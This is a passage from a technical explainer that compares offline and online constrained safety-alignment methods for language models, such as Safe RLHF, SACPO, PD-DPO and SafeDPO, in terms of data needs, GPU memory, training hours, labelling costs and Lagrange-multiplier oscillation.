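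The quality of π_r matters less than one might expect. Du and colleagues trained it on smaller and smaller shares of the roughly 27,000 helpfulness pairs, then ran the second stage with λ = 3. With only 1% of the pairs, the final model's average helpfulness score fell from 0.14 to −0.69, while its harmlessness rose from 10.60 to 12.12. This shift is expected from the loss, because a barely trained π_r is close to π_ref, so the second stage becomes plain DPO on the harm labels.

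PD-DPO also has several versions. The one with a convergence proof repeats the second stage for many rounds. In each round, human annotators judge whether new responses are safe, and their judgements are used to update λ. The final output is a policy picked at random from all the rounds. This version also allows only policies whose implied reward and cost stay within fixed bounds. In their experiments, Du and colleagues left out the bounds and replaced the repeated human judgements. Their basic version trains once at a fixed λ of 1, 2, 3 or 4. Another, PD-DPO-adaLag, continues from the λ = 2 model and adjusts λ using a cost model.

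The loss divides by λ, so it is undefined at λ = 0, a value the published update rule permits. PD-DPO-adaLag avoids this small problem by updating log λ, as Safe RLHF does.

### Swapping pairs by safety label

SafeDPO, which Kim, Jang and colleagues proposed in 2025, needs neither scores nor a helpful policy. As Du and colleagues describe it, the method starts from the helpfulness labels, swaps the preferred and rejected responses whenever the preferred one is unsafe and the other is safe, and then runs DPO on the edited data. The original recipe also includes extra supervised fine-tuning on the preference data before DPO. Du and colleagues skipped this step in their comparison so that every method started from the same model.

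The swapping rule contains no λ. For a pair with one safe and one unsafe response, it has the same effect as ranking by r − λc with a very large λ, because the safe response ranks first however helpful the unsafe one is. In the toy problem, the refusal would rank first in every pair, and the policy would move towards always refusing. That is much stricter than requiring an average cost of zero, and the rule has no threshold to relax.

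The rule as described doesn't change pairs where both responses are unsafe, so the more helpful of two harmful answers stays preferred. This could matter a good deal, because 44% of the pairs in the first round of Safe RLHF data had two unsafe responses. The rule also ignores degrees of harm, since it uses only the safe and unsafe labels and not the annotators' comparisons of which response is more harmful. Du and colleagues say that SafeDPO learns inefficiently about cost, and discarding these comparisons is a plausible reason.

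### How offline are these methods?

Once λ has been chosen, SACPO and fixed-λ PD-DPO are fully offline, because their losses use only stored pairs and the probabilities that two models assign to them. SafeDPO, as described, is also fully offline.

The other methods generate text at some stage. MoCAN generates it before the policy trains. In one example, Huang and colleagues sampled 128 responses from the reference model for each of 1,000 prompts and scored all 128,000. PeCAN also samples from the reference model, but it records the probabilities that its policies give to each response instead of scoring the responses with a reward model and a safety model.

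In every round of C-DPO training, the current policy generates four responses of up to 512 tokens to each of 1,000 prompts, and the cost model scores them. The 15 rounds listed in its settings would produce 60,000 responses. PD-DPO-adaLag also uses a cost model to evaluate the current policy during training, but only for 20 steps with a batch size of 16.

C-DPO and PD-DPO-adaLag generate new responses only to measure the average cost and adjust λ. They train the policy on stored pairs, whereas PPO-Lagrangian bases every policy update on the scores of responses the policy has just written.

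Training on a fixed set of stored preference pairs limits what the policy can learn. Du and colleagues' guarantee for PD-DPO becomes weak when those pairs cover the relevant responses poorly, because harm labels on one kind of answer provide little information about another. They propose O-PD-DPO, which collects new preference pairs during training and adds a bonus that encourages the policy to try responses the data doesn't cover. Its guarantee doesn't depend on the coverage of the stored pairs, but it is no longer an offline method, and their experiments test only the other versions.

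The table lists what each method needs before its final stage, besides the reference model and the stored pairs. "DPO (π_ref, β)" means the DPO loss with π_ref as the reference and β as the strength of the penalty.

| Method | Needed before the final stage | Labels in the final stage | Final loss | New responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-DPO | Reward model, cost model | Ranking by r − λc | DPO (π_ref, β) | From the policy, every round |
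| MoCAN | Reward model, safety model, λ | Random draws based on r − λc | DPO (π_ref, β) | From the reference model, before training |
| PeCAN | Helpful policy, safe policy, λ | Random draws based on the two policies' probabilities | DPO (π_ref, β) | From the reference model, before training |
| SACPO | Helpful policy, λ | Safety labels | DPO (π_r, β/λ), or KTO | None |
| P-SACPO | Helpful policy, over-cautious policy | None | None; averages weights | None |
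| PD-DPO, fixed λ | Helpful policy, λ | Harm labels | DPO (π_r, β/λ) after cancelling π_ref | None |
| PD-DPO-adaLag | Helpful policy, PD-DPO model at λ = 2, cost model | Harm labels | The same, with λ changing | From the policy, during training |
| SafeDPO | Safe and unsafe marks on each response | Helpfulness labels, swapped where only the preferred response is unsafe | DPO (π_ref, β) | None |

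## How many models does each method keep in memory?

PPO-Lagrangian keeps six networks in memory while the policy trains, and it updates three of them. Most offline methods end with a stage that holds two networks and updates one. At 7 billion parameters per network, these networks take up roughly 420 GB for PPO-Lagrangian and 140 GB for a typical offline method, if both methods train every weight in the networks they update and use no memory-saving techniques. Those techniques are common, and some greatly reduce the gap.

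### Counting the networks

Du and colleagues compare methods by how many models each one must train. They count three for Safe RLHF: the reward model, the cost model and the policy. They exclude the reference model, which every method starts from and none trains, and the two critics, which Safe RLHF trains but which they presumably omit because they aren't used after training.

The table below lists their count alongside three others. "Trained at any stage" includes models that someone else trained in advance, and the final stage is the one that produces the finished policy.

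| Method | Du and colleagues' count | Trained at any stage | Present in final stage | Updated in final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| C-DPO | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| MoCAN | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| PeCAN | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| SACPO | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| P-SACPO | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| PD-DPO, fixed λ | 2 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 1 |
| PD-DPO-adaLag | Not listed | 3 | 3 or 4 | 1 |
| SafeDPO | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

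PD-DPO keeps two or three models in memory. Its loss can be computed with only the policy and the helpful policy because π_ref cancels out, but code that follows the published formula literally also loads π_ref.

For the offline methods, the number of trained models is a better guide to disk space and total training work than to GPU memory. Du and colleagues argue that training two models instead of three "significantly reduces memory costs", but this doesn't follow for these methods. MoCAN trains its three models one after another, so the GPU only needs enough memory for the largest stage, and its final DPO run needs no more networks than SACPO or PD-DPO. C-DPO loads its cost model between DPO runs, when the policy isn't training.

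### Bytes per parameter

A network in training takes far more memory than a frozen one of the same size, so memory use depends on how many networks are being trained as well as on the total number. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) estimates 18 bytes per parameter for a network in training and 2 bytes per parameter for a frozen one.

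The 2 bytes are the weight itself, stored as a 16-bit number. Training usually also keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight (4 bytes), because many updates are too small to register in 16 bits. The standard optimizer, Adam, stores two running averages per weight (8 bytes), and a 32-bit gradient takes another 4 bytes, for a total of 18. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li et al., 2026) uses 16 bytes instead, which corresponds to 16-bit gradients and lowers the totals by about a tenth.

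For a 7-billion-parameter model, Srivastava and Aggarwal put supervised fine-tuning at 126 GB. The other figures here are arithmetic with the same rule.

| Final stage | Updated | Frozen | Bytes per parameter | Memory at 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 | 0 | 18 | 126 GB |
| DPO, C-DPO, MoCAN, PeCAN, SACPO, SafeDPO | 1 | 1 | 20 | 140 GB |
| PD-DPO, with π_ref loaded | 1 | 2 | 22 | 154 GB |
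| PD-DPO-adaLag, with π_ref loaded | 1 | 3 | 24 | 168 GB |
| Ordinary PPO | 2 | 2 | 40 | 280 GB |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 3 | 60 | 420 GB |

All six networks in Safe RLHF are the same size, so the rule applies directly. The policy and the two critics use 378 of the 420 GB. The reference, reward and cost models use the other 42 GB, so removing all three would reduce memory use by only a tenth.

This is also why counting three trained models for Safe RLHF is misleading. The count includes the reward and cost models, which together take 28 GB during reinforcement learning, and leaves out the critics, which take 252 GB. Du and colleagues are right that Safe RLHF needs much more memory than PD-DPO, but the critics are the main reason.

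### What the rule leaves out

Srivastava and Aggarwal exclude activations, the generation cache and communication buffers, because these depend on the implementation. Activations are the intermediate results of a forward pass, which the backward pass needs to compute gradients. Frozen networks also need less activation memory, because a network that runs only forward can reuse the same buffers from one layer to the next (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026).

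The generation cache stores results for earlier tokens so that the policy doesn't recompute them for each new token. In LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers of width 4,096, each token adds two 16-bit vectors per layer, or about half a megabyte. A 512-token response therefore needs about 0.27 GB, and 32 responses in progress at once need 8.6 GB, plus memory for the prompts. PPO-Lagrangian needs this memory in every step, but the fully offline methods don't.

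Actual memory use can be much higher than the rule's estimate. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) reports GPU memory for ordinary DPO on a model with 8.03 billion parameters, split across eight GPUs. In theory, the policy's weights, gradients and optimizer state take 128 GB, but the measured total across the eight GPUs was about 237 GB. The frozen reference copy, activations, and memory that the software had reserved but not filled account for some of the difference. The 140 GB estimate for fully training a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO is therefore best treated as a minimum, and a real run may need considerably more.

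### The hardware in the two experiments

Du and colleagues report that Safe RLHF needed eight 80 GB A800 GPUs. Dividing the 420 GB evenly would put 52.5 GB on each GPU and leave 27.5 GB for everything else. *RAST* (2025), a paper on transferring reasoning skills from small models to large ones, estimates that activations take 12 to 25 GB per GPU in reinforcement learning, so eight GPUs look about right for full training.

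Du and colleagues ran fixed-λ PD-DPO on a single GH200 GPU with 96 GB, even though the trained policy alone should take 126 GB. Their appendix lists two settings related to memory, 16-bit computation and gradient checkpointing. Checkpointing discards most activations and recomputes them during the backward pass, so it doesn't reduce the 126 GB. Computing in 16 bits doesn't necessarily reduce it either, because a run can still store its weights and optimizer state in 32 bits, as the DPO run on the 8-billion-parameter model did.

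So the appendix doesn't explain how the run fit. There are a few possibilities, and the arithmetic for each includes 28 GB for two frozen networks:

- The optimizer state could have been in the memory of the CPU, leaving about 56 GB on the GPU.
- The weights, gradients and optimizer state could all have been 16-bit numbers, with no 32-bit copy. This would take about 84 GB and leave only 12 GB for activations.
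- The team could have trained a small adapter instead of the full network, which would take a little over 42 GB.

The first possibility seems most likely, because the GH200 combines the GPU with a 72-core CPU, which suits it to moving data between the two. An adapter is less likely, because Du and colleagues list one for PeCAN but none for PD-DPO. PD-DPO also has a lower learning rate than PeCAN (3e-5 compared with 5e-4), and adapters usually need higher rates than full training.

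Safe RLHF had 6.7 times as much GPU memory as PD-DPO, but by the 18-byte rule it needs only 2.7 times as much. Safe RLHF had only 1.7 times as much as PD-DPO-adaLag, which ran on four GH200s with 384 GB in total. Neither comparison shows the minimum memory a method needs, since teams also add GPUs to finish sooner.

Du and colleagues also state that Beaver-v3 "cannot be run on a single GH200 GPU". They evaluated the released model without repeating its training, so this is a claim about requirements, not a report of a failed run. The claim holds for full training, where the six networks and their gradients would take 126 GB even with all the optimizer state in CPU memory. It doesn't hold for every way of running PPO-Lagrangian, because training with adapters needs much less memory.

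### Adapters and shared backbones

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a network's original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, it learns two matrices, A of size d × r and B of size r × k, and the network uses W + AB. This leaves r(d + k) values to train, where the rank r is a small number. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that is 65,536 values instead of 16.8 million. The original weights need only 2 bytes each, and only the adapter needs the memory-intensive gradients and optimizer state.

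With adapters, PPO-Lagrangian would need 84 GB for six frozen 7-billion-parameter networks at 14 GB each, plus about 1 GB for three rank-8 adapters. A DPO-like stage would need 28 GB.

Many of these frozen networks are copies of each other. In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the policy and the reference model differ only by the policy's adapter, so switching the adapter off gives the reference model without loading it separately. The same works for the critic and the reward model if the critic started as a copy of the reward model. They report that this uses about 20% less memory than ordinary LoRA, with no loss of performance.

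PPO-Lagrangian suits this approach well because each critic starts by default as a copy of the matching reward or cost model. Its six networks can then share three backbones (a backbone is every layer except the last one, called the head), which take up 42 GB in total.

Hydra-RLHF (Santacroce et al.) goes further by using one backbone for all the models. One head predicts the next token, another outputs a reward, and the policy and critic have separate adapters. The reward head takes almost no memory. In a network of width 4,096, a layer that outputs a single score has about 4,096 weights.

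They measured memory for ordinary PPO with LLaMA-7B on a machine with eight 80 GB A100s:

| Method | Batch size per GPU | Models, per GPU | Activations, per GPU | Total per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PPO (estimate) | 1 | 111.8 GB | 101.3 GB | 220 GB |
| PPO with LoRA | 1 | 53.2 GB | 12.5 GB | 68.0 GB |
| Hydra-PPO | 4 | 15.9 GB | 52.8 GB | 71.1 GB |

The 53.2 GB is close to the 56 GB that four frozen networks should take, and Hydra-PPO's 15.9 GB is close to one network plus adapters. Hydra-PPO's total memory use is no lower because the team used the freed memory for a larger batch. The figure for full PPO is less reliable because the run didn't fit on their machine, so they scaled the figure up from a 1.3-billion-parameter model. It is also a per-GPU figure, and it can be much higher than an eighth of 280 GB because their setup split only the optimizer state across GPUs, so every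 GPU held complete copies of the weights and gradients.

Sharing too many parameters between models can lower quality and make training unstable. When the policy and critic shared one adapter, Hydra-PPO with LLaMA-7B won only 46.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, less than the model before reinforcement learning, and the researchers found it very unstable. The standard version of Hydra-PPO won 55.5%, against 50.7% for PPO with LoRA. With the 1.3-billion-parameter model, however, Hydra-PPO won 52.3% and PPO with LoRA won 56.6%. The researchers didn't train full PPO because of its cost, so their results don't show how much quality is lost by using LoRA instead.

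The Hydra experiments did not train with a constraint. Hydra-style PPO-Lagrangian would need a third head for cost and a third adapter for the cost critic, on the same backbone. The calculated size of the weights would be about 14 GB, the same as for an offline method with adapters. No one has yet shown that one backbone can learn all three jobs well.

### Offloading and precomputing

Offloading moves data from GPU memory to CPU memory, which is larger and cheaper but slower to access. *RAST* treats offloading the optimizer state as common practice in reinforcement learning and leaves it out of its GPU estimates. The saving is largest for methods that train several networks. With 16-bit gradients, offloading reduces GPU memory use from 420 GB to 126 GB for PPO-Lagrangian and from 140 GB to 42 GB for a DPO-like stage. PPO-Lagrangian still needs three times as much GPU memory, but the difference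 shrinks from 280 GB to 84 GB. The offloaded data still takes up CPU memory, and moving it back and forth takes time.

Unlike PPO-Lagrangian, offline methods can also calculate their frozen networks' probabilities once, save them and unload the networks, because those networks only process stored responses. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an openly published recipe for training chatbots, did this for DPO on a 70-billion-parameter model. The project also processed the preferred and rejected responses in separate forward passes. In a test on Llama 3.1 with eight GPUs, the two changes lowered peak memory and left the training losses nearly identical.

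For the offline constrained methods, precomputing reduces the final stage to 126 GB, the same as supervised fine-tuning. It would also remove any memory difference between SACPO and PD-DPO, because the helpful policy's probabilities can be stored too. PPO-Lagrangian trains on responses generated during the current step, so its frozen networks have to be available throughout the run.

The table gives memory figures for networks with 7 billion parameters. The offline column assumes a policy and one frozen network. All figures leave out activations and the generation cache, and the adapter rows also leave out the small adapters.

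| Technique | PPO-Lagrangian | Offline final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Full training, everything on the GPU | 420 GB | 140 GB |
| Precomputed probabilities | Not possible | 126 GB |
| Optimizer state in CPU memory | 126 GB | 42 GB |
| Adapters, separate backbones | 84 GB | 28 GB |
| Adapters, copies share a backbone | 42 GB | 14 GB |
| Adapters, one backbone for everything | 14 GB | 14 GB |

Once the models are this small, activations and the generation cache take up most of the memory. PPO-Lagrangian would still need more memory than an offline method because of its generation cache, but batch size and response length would affect the total more than the number of networks.

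### Online training without critics

The critics take 252 of PPO-Lagrangian's 420 GB, so the most direct saving is to remove them. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does this by sampling several responses to each prompt and comparing them with one another. If response i has score s_i, its advantage is

A_i = (s_i − mean(s)) / std(s),

where the mean and standard deviation are over the responses to that prompt. The group's average replaces the critic's prediction, and every token in a response gets the same advantage.

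A constrained version can use s_i = r_i − λ·c_i and update λ from the average cost, as PPO-Lagrangian does. It keeps the policy, reference model, reward model and cost model in memory, which takes 168 GB at 24 bytes per parameter. That is 14 GB more than PD-DPO with π_ref loaded and the same as PD-DPO-adaLag. On this accounting, most of the memory gap between PPO-Lagrangian and the offline methods comes from the critics, not from training online.

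*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, says that dropping the critic from ordinary PPO gives back "close to half the run's memory". Under the 18-byte rule, the saving is 45%. PPO-Lagrangian has two critics, and dropping both would save 60%.

Measurements by Li and colleagues suggest some caution about such percentages. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with PPO on eight A100s, freezing the critic instead of removing it. By their 16-byte accounting, this should cut the memory for the policy and critic by 44%, or 7.0 GB per GPU. Peak reserved memory fell by 9.4 GB, from 32.4 to 23.0 GB, but peak memory in use fell by only 3.1 GB, from 22.0 to 18.9 GB. Freezing also doesn't lower the peak for the whole project, because they first had to train the critic with 800 steps of ordinary PPO.

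Two papers describe methods close to constrained GRPO for safety. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives SAFETY-GRPO, which alternates a GRPO update with an update of the multipliers. Its reward is −λ·c, with no term for helpfulness, so it searches for the nearest policy that meets the constraint, which may not be the most helpful one. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) trains a single reward model to score several qualities, but combines the scores into one reward without a threshold or a multiplier. Using a single scoring model in constrained GRPO would reduce its total memory to 154 GB, the same as PD-DPO. The totals for constrained GRPO are calculated, not measured.

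GRPO needs larger groups than Safe RLHF's two responses per prompt. With only two, the formula always gives the better response an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however large the difference between them. Li and colleagues sampled eight per prompt. Generating four times as many responses at once would make the cache four times as large. Generating them in smaller batches would reduce the cache but take longer.

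## How many GPU hours does each method take?

One round of Safe RLHF took 80 to 160 GPU hours for a 7-billion-parameter model. A two-stage offline method such as SACPO should take about 30 on the same chips with the same data, but that figure is a calculated estimate. The same calculation also gives about 30 for Safe RLHF, so most of the gap seems to come from inefficient GPU use in the online run rather than from extra computation.

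### The reported times

Dai and colleagues report that one round of training took 10 to 20 hours on eight A800 GPUs, depending on response length. That is 80 to 160 GPU hours per round, or 240 to 480 for the three rounds that produced Beaver-v3.

Du and colleagues ran both DPO stages of fixed-λ PD-DPO on one GH200. They report a time only for the extra stage of PD-DPO-adaLag, which took less than an hour on four GH200s, or under 4 GPU hours. This figure excludes training the λ = 2 policy that the stage starts from and the ready-made cost model that it uses.

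On average, the 20 steps of the adaLag stage took less than three minutes each, and the roughly 300 steps in the first round of Safe RLHF took two to four minutes each. The steps took similar amounts of time, so the adaLag stage may be short mainly because it has so few of them.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models with Safe RLHF on four 80 GB A100s and with SafeDPO on two. The hardware description gives no running times, so it isn't enough to calculate either method's GPU hours.

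For a timed comparison of online and offline training, there is an older study without any constraint. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 100,000 samples with ordinary PPO and three offline methods:

- Filtering trains only on responses that score above a threshold.
- Reward-weighted regression trains on all responses but gives more weight to those with high scores.
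- Conditional alignment writes each response's score into the prompt, then asks for a high score when the model is in use.

PPO took 730 A100 hours, about 11 times the 65 that conditional alignment took. None of the three methods is DPO, which requires more computation per example.

| Training | Model size | Chips | GPU hours | What the time includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, one round (Dai and colleagues) | 7 billion | 8 A800 | 80–160 | Policy training; unclear for reward and cost models |
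| PD-DPO, fixed λ (Du and colleagues) | 7 billion | 1 GH200 | Hardware only | – |
| PD-DPO-adaLag, extra stage (Du and colleagues) | 7 billion | 4 GH200 | Under 4 | Last 20 steps |
| Safe RLHF (Chittepu and colleagues) | 3 billion | 4 A100 | Hardware only | – |
| SafeDPO (Chittepu and colleagues) | 3 billion | 2 A100 | Hardware only | – |
| PPO (Hu and colleagues) | 8 billion | 96 A100 | 730 | Generation, scoring and training |
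| Conditional alignment (Hu and colleagues) | 8 billion | 32 A100 | 65 | Generation, scoring and training |
| Reward-weighted regression (Hu and colleagues) | 8 billion | 32 A100 | 64 | Generation, scoring and training |
| Filtering (Hu and colleagues) | 8 billion | 32 A100 | 27.5 | Generation, scoring and training |

### What the Safe RLHF hours include

Dai and colleagues don't say whether the 10 to 20 hours include training each round's new reward and cost models.

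A rough calculation suggests that it makes little difference. A forward pass takes about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and a backward pass takes about 4. All these runs used gradient checkpointing, which repeats the forward pass and brings the total for training to about 8. An A800 can do at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 40% of that is a reasonable assumption for a well-run job.

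The first-round dataset has 31,335 pairs. If every response used the full 512 tokens, two passes through the data would process 64 million tokens and take about 8 GPU hours per model. The reward model and the cost model together would take about 16 GPU hours, which is 10% to 20% of the reported time.

In the first round of reinforcement learning, the policy made three passes through 5,318 prompts and generated two responses per prompt on each pass, for a total of about 32,000. The reported time works out to 9 to 18 GPU seconds per response.

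Each response requires six forward passes and four gradient updates, which total 44 operations per parameter per token. This comes to about 11 GPU hours for the whole round, excluding generation. The actual run took 7 to 14 times as long.

### Why generation takes so long

A GPU has to read every weight in the policy to produce one token. A 7-billion-parameter model has 14 GB of 16-bit weights, and an A100 reads about 2,000 GB per second. Each token therefore takes at least 7 milliseconds, and a 512-token response takes at least 3.6 seconds. The single forward pass that scores the finished response takes about 0.06 seconds.

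Batching accounts for most of the difference, because a GPU can read the weights once and add a token to many responses. In Safe RLHF, each GPU worked on 16 prompts at a time, or 32 responses. If memory bandwidth were the only limit on speed, generating all 32,000 responses would take about one GPU hour. At 1,500 tokens per second, roughly the faster rate in Wang and colleagues' test, it would take three GPU hours.

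Even with those three hours, the calculated total is only 14 GPU hours. Dai and colleagues don't break down their time, so it is hard to say what took up the rest. One likely cause is that six large networks did not fit on each GPU. If the software splits the policy's weights across eight GPUs, the GPUs may have to exchange those weights for every token.

Hu and colleagues give two reasons for PPO's long running time. The first is that its parts wait for one another. They ran PPO on 12 machines with eight GPUs each, using eight machines for the policy, two for the critic, and one each for the reward model and the reference model. The reward and reference machines sit idle while the policy trains, but their GPU hours still count. If all 96 GPUs were allocated for the whole run, PPO took about 7.6 hours, less than four times the 2 hours that conditional alignment took on 32 GPUs.

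Their second reason is that the compute needed for generation grows with the square of the response length. This is less convincing, because the compute needed for attention in a training pass grows in the same way.

The 11-to-1 ratio also comes from a system that Hu and colleagues had barely optimised for generation. They chose a layout meant for models of around 70 billion parameters to expose problems that would appear at that size, so it was a poor fit for an 8-billion-parameter model.

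A faster generation engine reduces only generation time. If generation takes a fraction g of the total time and the engine is k times faster, the new total is (1 − g) + g/k of the old one. At Wang and colleagues' generation share of 68.4%, a tenfold speedup would reduce a Safe RLHF round from 80–160 GPU hours to 31–61, and instant generation would reduce it to 25–51. At the 81.2% share in Sheng and colleagues' slowest case, instant generation would reduce it to 15–30. These are projections, and Safe RLHF's own generation share could be higher or lower.

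### A budget for one policy and for five thresholds

The table below gives the estimated A800 hours for a complete pipeline with a 7-billion-parameter model, starting from an existing reference model and labelled pairs. Only the first row uses a measured time for the main stage. The other rows are based on an assumed 40% efficiency, 512-token responses and generation at 1,500 tokens per second per GPU.

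A DPO run makes three passes through the 31,335 pairs. Each token takes 8 operations per parameter for the policy and 2 for the reference model, for a total of 15 GPU hours per run. "Shared" work happens once, however many policies the developer trains.

| Method | Shared | Each policy | One policy | Five policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian, measured speed | 16 | 80–160 | 96–176 | 416–816 |
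| PPO-Lagrangian, calculated | 16 | 14 | 30 | 86 |
| SACPO or fixed-λ PD-DPO | 15 | 15 | 30 | 90 |
| P-SACPO | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| MoCAN | 34 | 15 | 49 | 109 |
| C-DPO | 17 | 43 | 60 | 232 |
| PD-DPO-adaLag | 38 | Under 13 | Under 51 | Under 103 |
| SafeDPO | 0 | 15 | 15 | No threshold to vary |

If the measured hours already include the reward and cost models, the first row falls to 80–160 for one policy and 336–736 for five.

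MoCAN's shared work consists of training the reward and cost models (16 hours), generating 128,000 responses (12), scoring them (4) and scoring the stored pairs (2). The C-DPO row is based on an assumed single pass through its 15,000 pairs in each of its 15 rounds. With three passes per round, five policies would take almost 600 GPU hours, which is within the measured range for PPO-Lagrangian.

For PD-DPO-adaLag, the shared work includes two DPO runs and a cost model. The method's last stage took under 4 GH200 hours, which is counted here as under 13 A800 hours because a GH200 has roughly three times the peak speed of an A800.

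The GPU hours PPO-Lagrangian needs depend heavily on the software, as its two rows show. At the measured speed, training for five thresholds takes about five to nine times as many GPU hours as with SACPO. At the calculated speed, the two methods take about the same number, because PPO-Lagrangian trains on only 32,000 responses while three passes of DPO cover 188,000. Real DPO runs will also fall short of the assumed efficiency, but probably by less than PPO-Lagrangian runs, since they repeat one simple training step without stopping to generate text.

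### When the offline methods lose part of their advantage

Some offline methods generate more responses than PPO-Lagrangian. MoCAN generates 128,000, four times as many as the policy generated in the first round of Safe RLHF, and C-DPO generates 60,000, almost twice as many. MoCAN can still generate its responses with little compute, because they all come from a frozen model and a dedicated engine can produce them in large batches. C-DPO has to stop training 15 times to generate its responses.

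Finding a suitable λ by trial and error takes more GPU hours. SACPO and fixed-λ PD-DPO train with a preset λ, so the five policies in the table use five values of λ and may all miss a particular threshold. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts λ during the run. At its measured speed, one run takes as many GPU hours as 5 to 10 second-stage DPO runs. A developer who needs more DPO runs than that to meet one threshold no longer saves GPU hours, and a faster online system would lower the break-even number. Du and colleagues trained at four values of λ, which by this arithmetic takes 75 GPU hours, including the shared helpful policy.

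Online methods with fixed weights have the same problem. To compare Safe RLHF with a constant weight on cost, Dai and colleagues ran seven versions with weights from 0.01 to 100. If each took as long as a Safe RLHF run, the seven runs used 560 to 1,120 GPU hours in total. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts λ automatically, which can avoid the need for several such runs. A comparison of single runs leaves out this advantage.

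Changing the threshold usually means another PPO-Lagrangian run, and careful researchers repeat each setting with several random seeds. At the measured speed, PPO-Lagrangian would take 1,200 to 2,400 GPU hours to cover five thresholds with three seeds each. SACPO would take about 240 GPU hours to train the same 15 policies if they all shared one helpful policy, or 270 if each seed had its own.

PD-DPO-adaLag reduces the compute needed for a threshold sweep by starting each run from the same PD-DPO policy. Du and colleagues tried four thresholds between 1.4 and 1.6, which would have taken less than 16 GH200 hours at the reported rate. The average helpfulness score rose from −9.96 at a threshold of 1.495 to −4.26 at 1.5, so a sweep of five widely spaced thresholds could easily miss the useful range.

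### Testing thresholds before training

A developer can narrow the range before training any policy. Chittepu and colleagues kept the model frozen, generated 20 responses to each prompt and selected the one with the highest r − λc. To find λ, they first generated 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts and scored each response for reward and cost. These scores don't depend on the threshold, so a developer can reuse the same 40,000 responses for any number of thresholds. At the rates assumed above, generating and scoring them for a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 5 GPU hours.

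The calibration test covered eight thresholds for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. At −2 and −3, the calibrated λ was zero because the responses with the highest reward already had an average cost of −3.5. It was 0.6 at −4 and 17.4 at −4.5, and the base model could not reach −5. A developer planning five PPO-Lagrangian runs could use such a test to skip the two whose thresholds have no effect. A trained policy can behave differently from the best of 20 samples, so the test narrows the search but does not replace the final runs.

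If the frozen model stays in use permanently, compute moves from training to inference. With 7-billion-parameter models, the 19 extra responses and the scoring would add about 9 GPU seconds to every request. After roughly 6,000 requests, this would exceed the 15 GPU hours that another DPO run takes.

### Labels and equipment

Dai and colleagues spent about $70,000 on annotation and $120,000 on training equipment. The three rounds contain 95,158 labelled pairs, so each pair cost about 74 cents to label if all the annotation money went on those pairs. That would pay for five or six minutes of a crowdworker's time at the stated wages of $7.02 to $9.09 per hour.

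The equipment figure is more likely the cost of the hardware than the price of the training runs. If it covered only the three rounds, which took 240 to 480 GPU hours, the price would be $250 to $500 per GPU hour. The team also used the hardware for the comparison experiments and could keep using it afterwards.

At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, three rounds of Safe RLHF would cost $480 to $960 in GPU time, while labels for a single round cost about $23,000. Replacing PPO-Lagrangian with SACPO for one policy would save about $130 to $290 at the measured speed. SACPO also needs helpfulness and safety labels, so a team that has to collect its own data would save little by switching. For a team that uses the public PKU-SafeRLHF data, the labels are free, so GPU time is a much larger part of the budget.

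## Does the Lagrange multiplier oscillate in PPO-Lagrangian, and why?

The multiplier λ can oscillate in PPO-Lagrangian because it responds to harm the policy has already produced, and the policy then takes time to adjust to λ. Researchers have recorded clear swings in simulated robot tasks. The evidence for language models is much more limited, consisting mainly of one training curve from an ordinary run and one experiment with step sizes chosen to provoke instability.

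### How a delay causes overshoot

Under the plain additive update, each step adds η·J_C to λ, where η is the step size and J_C is the average cost minus the threshold. Unless λ hits its floor at zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all past J_C values, so it rises as long as the cost is above the threshold. If the policy is still responding to earlier increases when the cost reaches the threshold, the cost continues to fall and λ is already too high. λ can only decrease while the cost is below the threshold, so a period of excessive harm makes the policy too cautious for a while afterward.

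The toy problem from the first section shows how much delay matters. Its expected cost at multiplier λ is tanh(1 − λ), and the right multiplier is 1. If the policy responds fully and at once, the update is

λ_(k+1) = λ_k + η·tanh(1 − λ_k).

Close to the solution, tanh(x) is almost equal to x, so each update multiplies the gap between λ and 1 by 1 − η. The gap shrinks for any η below 2. When η is between 1 and 2, λ jumps from one side of the solution to the other but still settles.

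If the cost arrives one update late, the last term becomes tanh(1 − λ_(k−1)). The gap e then follows e_(k+1) = e_k − η·e_(k−1), whose solutions are powers of the roots of z² − z + η = 0. When η is above 0.25, the roots are complex and λ oscillates. The swings change in size by a factor of √η per update, so they die out only if η is below 1. A delay of one update therefore halves the largest usable step size and cuts the step size at which oscillation starts to a quarter of its former value.

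The table gives λ in three runs that start from zero.

| Update | No delay, η = 0.5 | One-step delay, η = 0.5 | One-step delay, η = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 1.04 | 1.93 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.88 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.12 |

In the first run, the multiplier never overshoots. In the second, it peaks at 1.15 on the fourth update, then settles. In the third, it keeps swinging between roughly 0.1 and 1.9, and the policy's probability of giving the dangerous answer swings between about 86% and 14%. The average over a full cycle looks acceptable, but the final policy depends on where in the cycle training stops.

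### Longer delays and steeper responses

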